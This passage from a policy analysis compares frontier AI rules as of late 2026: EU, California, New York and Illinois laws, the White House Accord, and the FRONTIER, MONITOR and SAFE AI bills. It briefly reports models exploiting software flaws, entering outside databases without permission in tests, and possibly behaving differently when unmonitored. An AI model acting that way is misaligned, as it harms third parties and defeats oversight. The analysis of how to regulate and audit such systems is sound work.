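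Both exceptions are sensible, since a minor update doesn't need the same tests as a new model and a company shouldn't have to hire someone unqualified. But similarity depends partly on benchmark results, and two models with the same scores can behave differently when they aren't monitored. The exception for a lack of evaluators could apply often, since only a few hundred people do this work full-time. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to check that a developer had made a real effort to find qualified evaluators.

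The European and Illinois rules would work well together. The code's evaluators test models and auditors in Illinois will examine the company's compliance, but neither group will necessarily do both.

Signatories must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Like the states' transparency reports, this report may come after weeks of internal use. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Five days is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois normally allow, but shorter than California's 15 days.

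Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the code, according to a copy of the Commission's page hosted by the website AI for Less Suffering. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, while Meta announced that it would not. The AI Office chairs a task force of signatories, which is meant to help them apply the code consistently. Mistral and xAI both failed the Future of Life Institute's index, partly because they disclosed so little, but they may have given the AI Office information that isn't public.

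According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. It can then request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled. None of the three state laws creates a power to recall a model. Removing a model from the European market wouldn't necessarily stop its developer from using it internally, but the threat of a recall gives companies a much stronger reason to comply than a $1 million fine does.

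### Carnegie's report on California's first year

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". Under this approach, developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims.

On 10 November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting this into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" but say it should not be the last. They found that in the year after it passed, hypothetical risks became documented concerns, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early and leave the public exposed if they wait, and that the law offers a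 way out of this dilemma by producing evidence later legislators can use.

Much still depends on how California carries out the law. Singer and colleagues point to decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. They also want the state to strengthen its evaluation capacity, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

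These recommendations address gaps in the law. The gap in verification may be larger than the report's summary suggests. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express right to inspect a model, read an unredacted framework or order an audit. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first needs some reason to suspect it is false.

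One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law, though the contributors finished their work on the report before they moved. Their expertise is useful, but the report's favourable view of the basic approach probably deserves a little less weight than a complete outsider's would.

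### Arguments for and against state rules

Supporters of state rules argue that states need to act because Congress hasn't. Brookings describes California as a test bed for governing frontier models, and Singer and colleagues expect its experience to help federal policymakers. State laws can also spread quickly. New York and Illinois adopted California's template within a year, and Illinois then added the audit. If the audits work poorly, other states can leave them out.

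The main objection to state laws is that companies will face different rules in every state. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. Five or ten more definitions like that would add cost without necessarily making anyone safer. President Trump made a similar argument in an executive order of 11 December 2025. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

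This objection is fairly weak against the three existing laws. They have the same thresholds and nearly the same frameworks, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will meet all three deadlines. The objection would be stronger if other states followed Michigan's bill. Reason Foundation itself suggests that SB 53 could serve as a common model, despite its flaws.

Other critics think the laws ask too little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. That analysis came out ten days after the law took effect, so it assesses the law's wording rather than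 its results. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence for the same criticism, because they showed that models could attack real organisations without the attacks meeting the definition of a critical safety incident.

All three states will let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by complying with an equivalent federal standard, once the state has recognised that standard. Illinois will recognise a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

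## Proposals for US federal and international oversight

Congress hasn't yet passed a federal standard that could replace state rules on incident reports. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies instead, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can halt a release under export-control law. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

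### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, though some reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text fits on one page and sets out four layers of checks, including review by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. The Accord's title doesn't refer only to future systems, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

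Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index signed. Mistral and the three Chinese companies did not, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement before the White House had released the text.

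The administration can still apply pressure informally. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that want federal contracts, or want to avoid trouble over their next release, have reason to comply.

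State law could give the Accord some of the legal force it lacks. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If a company includes its promise of an outside auditor in that framework, breaking the promise could cost it up to $1 million. Because of that risk, the company's lawyers may well advise leaving the promise out.

The signatories and the White House disagree about how much the Accord settles. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

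### The December deadlines

The companies and the task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

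The audit itself has no set date. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December that covers a single product and sets no due date for the report. It is also unclear what the auditor would check. The companies and the government haven't fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

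The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards do. This could be useful if they point out weaknesses in a draft. But an auditor that helps write a standard and then checks the company against it is partly auditing its own work, which was one of the problems at Enron.

The deadline probably changes little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators. It could matter more at SpaceX, where even a narrow audit would be notable because the Future of Life Institute had found no public plan from xAI for controlling internal use. However, four weeks is a short time to find a qualified auditor, especially when several companies are looking at once.

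### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, days after the model's release on 9 June 2026. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and to foreign nationals, so they can apply to a model that customers around the world use online.

The order kept the Fable line off the market only briefly. Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5.1 in September, and the public could use Fable 5.2 by November.

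The federal government can already stop a commercial release quickly, but it has no public procedure for deciding when to do so. Export-control law doesn't require a safety test before the government intervenes, and it sets no level of risk for developers to stay below. A statute could specify what developers have to prove and help the public see whether officials had acted on a dangerous test result or for some other reason.

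Export controls are also poorly suited to regulating internal deployment. They can restrict what a company's foreign staff may use, but they don't cover an American engineer running an unreleased model in California, because that isn't an export.

### From the June draft to the revised FRONTIER Act

The longest-running federal proposal began as a draft by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

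Trahan and Obernolte introduced a fuller version on 23 July, with four other members from both parties. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, which covers more than public release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the three state laws.

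The duties in the July bill also resemble those in the states. They include safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with more required of larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Large developers would report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

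The bill's main new idea was the independent verification organisation, a private body that would examine developers under a federal licence. The government could revoke the licence if the organisation's work was poor.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed some of this but had two serious objections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* said that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

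Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The revision keeps the verification organisations, so the federal government would still not do the testing itself. The larger change is that the new version doesn't override stronger state laws, which would leave the Illinois audit in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). TheWRITEUP also reports that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan is still talking to him. A single national standard was one of the July version's main attractions for its Republican sponsors, so Trahan may have lost a co-sponsor by making this concession to the states.

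### The rival designs

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would carry out the examinations, as in the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

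Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

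| Proposal | Who examines | Power to block a model | Other main terms | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private verifiers with a federal licence, which the government can revoke | Federal enforcement powers | Duties depend on the developer's size | Overrides state safeguards | H.R. 9925; Trahan has since revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive | Sponsored by Trahan, without Obernolte |
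| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Licensing of advanced models | Stronger ones survive | Senate bill from Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a model, with emergency powers almost at once | Tests before internal use; liability for a model's unintended actions; possible limits on the pace of development | Stronger ones survive | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
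| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Only if a court accepts that catastrophic risk is imminent | Narrower than the FRONTIER Act | Overrides some, in wording due for revision | Circulated privately, then leaked |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That seems plausible, since the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 without first proving to a judge that it was dangerous. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to issue, but it also has a fair point, because a court can protect a company from an arbitrary or political order.

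The word "imminent" is harder to defend. It suits a model that is about to help someone release a pathogen, but a misaligned model that passes a fault on to its successors might not cause a catastrophe for several generations. By the time the danger was imminent, the original model could be long out of use.

### How the designs treat six weeks of internal use

Suppose a developer wants its staff to start using a new model on 1 March and plans to release it on 15 April. That gap is roughly as long as the one between internal use and announcement for Claude Mythos Preview.

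Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before internal use begins on 1 March. Neither of the other two proposals would put an examiner in place by then. The MONITOR Act would require approval by 15 April, so the model could spend six weeks writing the company's code before anyone had to approve it. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the release could go ahead on 15 April unless the government blocked it.

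Liability, by contrast, applies after something has gone wrong. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to improve their controls even where no examiner had looked. But victims must know about the harm to sue, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about the intrusions in its tests had not noticed them.

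### The case for private verifiers

Fathom, the group that campaigns for licensed verification, makes the best case for private examiners. The July bill set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let competing organisations work out how to test for it. An organisation that found a better method could use it without waiting for Congress. Private firms can also pay more than the government.

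However, the standard is so general that two licensed verifiers could both apply it correctly to the same controls and disagree about whether those controls were adequate. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as having no binding federal safety standards.

Uneven strictness among licensed verifiers is a problem if developers choose their own. If the government licensed four strict verifiers and one lenient one, every developer could choose the lenient one. The government could revoke that firm's licence, but perhaps only after a failure had exposed its leniency. Assigning verifiers to developers, or rotating them, would address this better than licensing alone.

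An accountant's objection is that verification may come too late to find anything. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act needs records made at the time of the events, along with truly independent verification. An auditor can't reconstruct what an agent did months earlier if nobody kept a log. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August because the records still existed. A record-keeping rule costs little compared with an audit, and Congress could adopt it whichever kind of examiner it prefers.

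### The case for resident government examiners

A government evaluator draws a public salary and doesn't need the developer to hire them again. If the law guaranteed access, the developer also couldn't end the arrangement, as Anthropic could with METR, or limit the evaluator to approved colleagues, as OpenAI has done with Apollo. Government evaluation with guaranteed access would be closer to the bank supervision Amodei gave as a model than anything companies have offered so far.

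Testing before internal deployment would be hard to carry out, though. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and researchers try them out constantly. If each version needed a government test, research could move only as fast as examiners could test. The law could cover only major versions, but companies would then have a reason to call new versions minor. It would need to define a major version by something examiners can check, such as a jump in capability or wider access to the company's systems.

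Examiners in the Commerce Department would be independent of the companies but would still answer to the administration. An administration that wants American AI to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that slows it down. The White House's request in September to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute showed how quickly politics can affect testing. Publishing the examiners' findings, with redactions where necessary, would make them harder to suppress.

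The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness may be its timing. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on 1 February 2027, they would start in August 2028, seven months after the audit duty begins in Illinois. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay "a very, very long wait", given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but during those 18 months might have few examiners to advise on when to use them.

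### The case for approval before release

The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring a regulator's approval before a model is released. In a system of audits or inspections, a developer can release a model unless someone finds a problem. Under the Act, a lack of evidence would count against release. This answers the complaint that outside testing lets companies treat a failure to find danger as proof of safety.

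Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials have asked for limits on who can use the newest models, though the White House denies that it approves releases. If the government is going to influence releases anyway, published criteria would be better than private requests.

The administration is the most immediate obstacle. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, he had accepted "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Requiring approval could delay American companies, and a delay of several months would matter because new flagship models appear that often. This objection is weaker if approval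 is quick, and a statute could set the regulator a deadline.

A second objection is that a requirement for approval before release does not cover internal deployment. It could lead companies to keep their strongest models internal for longer, using them for research while they wait for approval. A company that mainly uses a model to build the next one might not apply at all.

### What could pass

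None of the proposals is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help Trahan and Schiff get hearings and votes. But overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the only Republican support for any of the three bills is a single backer of the SAFE AI Act.

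A statute based on the Accord might have the best chance of a presidential signature, because Trump has praised the Accord's terms and six large companies have accepted them. Congress could make the outside audit compulsory, set a date for finishing it, and require it to cover internal deployment. This would do much less than the SAFE AI Act, but it would fix the main faults in the December deadlines.

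### The Paris Call and the UN Secretary-General's appeal

American law would bind developers in China or Europe only where they do business in the United States. Two international initiatives in November 2026 aimed for broader coverage.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Under the "where appropriate" wording, a company could decide against outside testing of an internal model.

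The alerts are the more promising part because they require agreement only on what counts as serious and whom to call, not on how dangerous models are. A prompt warning of this kind might have prevented the UK institute's incident in July. But Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. Those two governments have the most direct power over eight of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, which belong to American or Chinese companies.

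António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants those governments included. On 23 November, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The appeal is not binding. A treaty could bind the countries that ratified it, but they would then need their own laws to bind companies. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to press for the framework for nearly all of the proposed one-year period.

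Independent oversight would be the hardest part to agree on. The United States and China would each want proof that the other's companies were complying, but neither would want to give inspectors secrets that could help a rival. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for roughly this purpose, but they did not expect it to be possible before late 2027, about when the Secretary-General's year ends.
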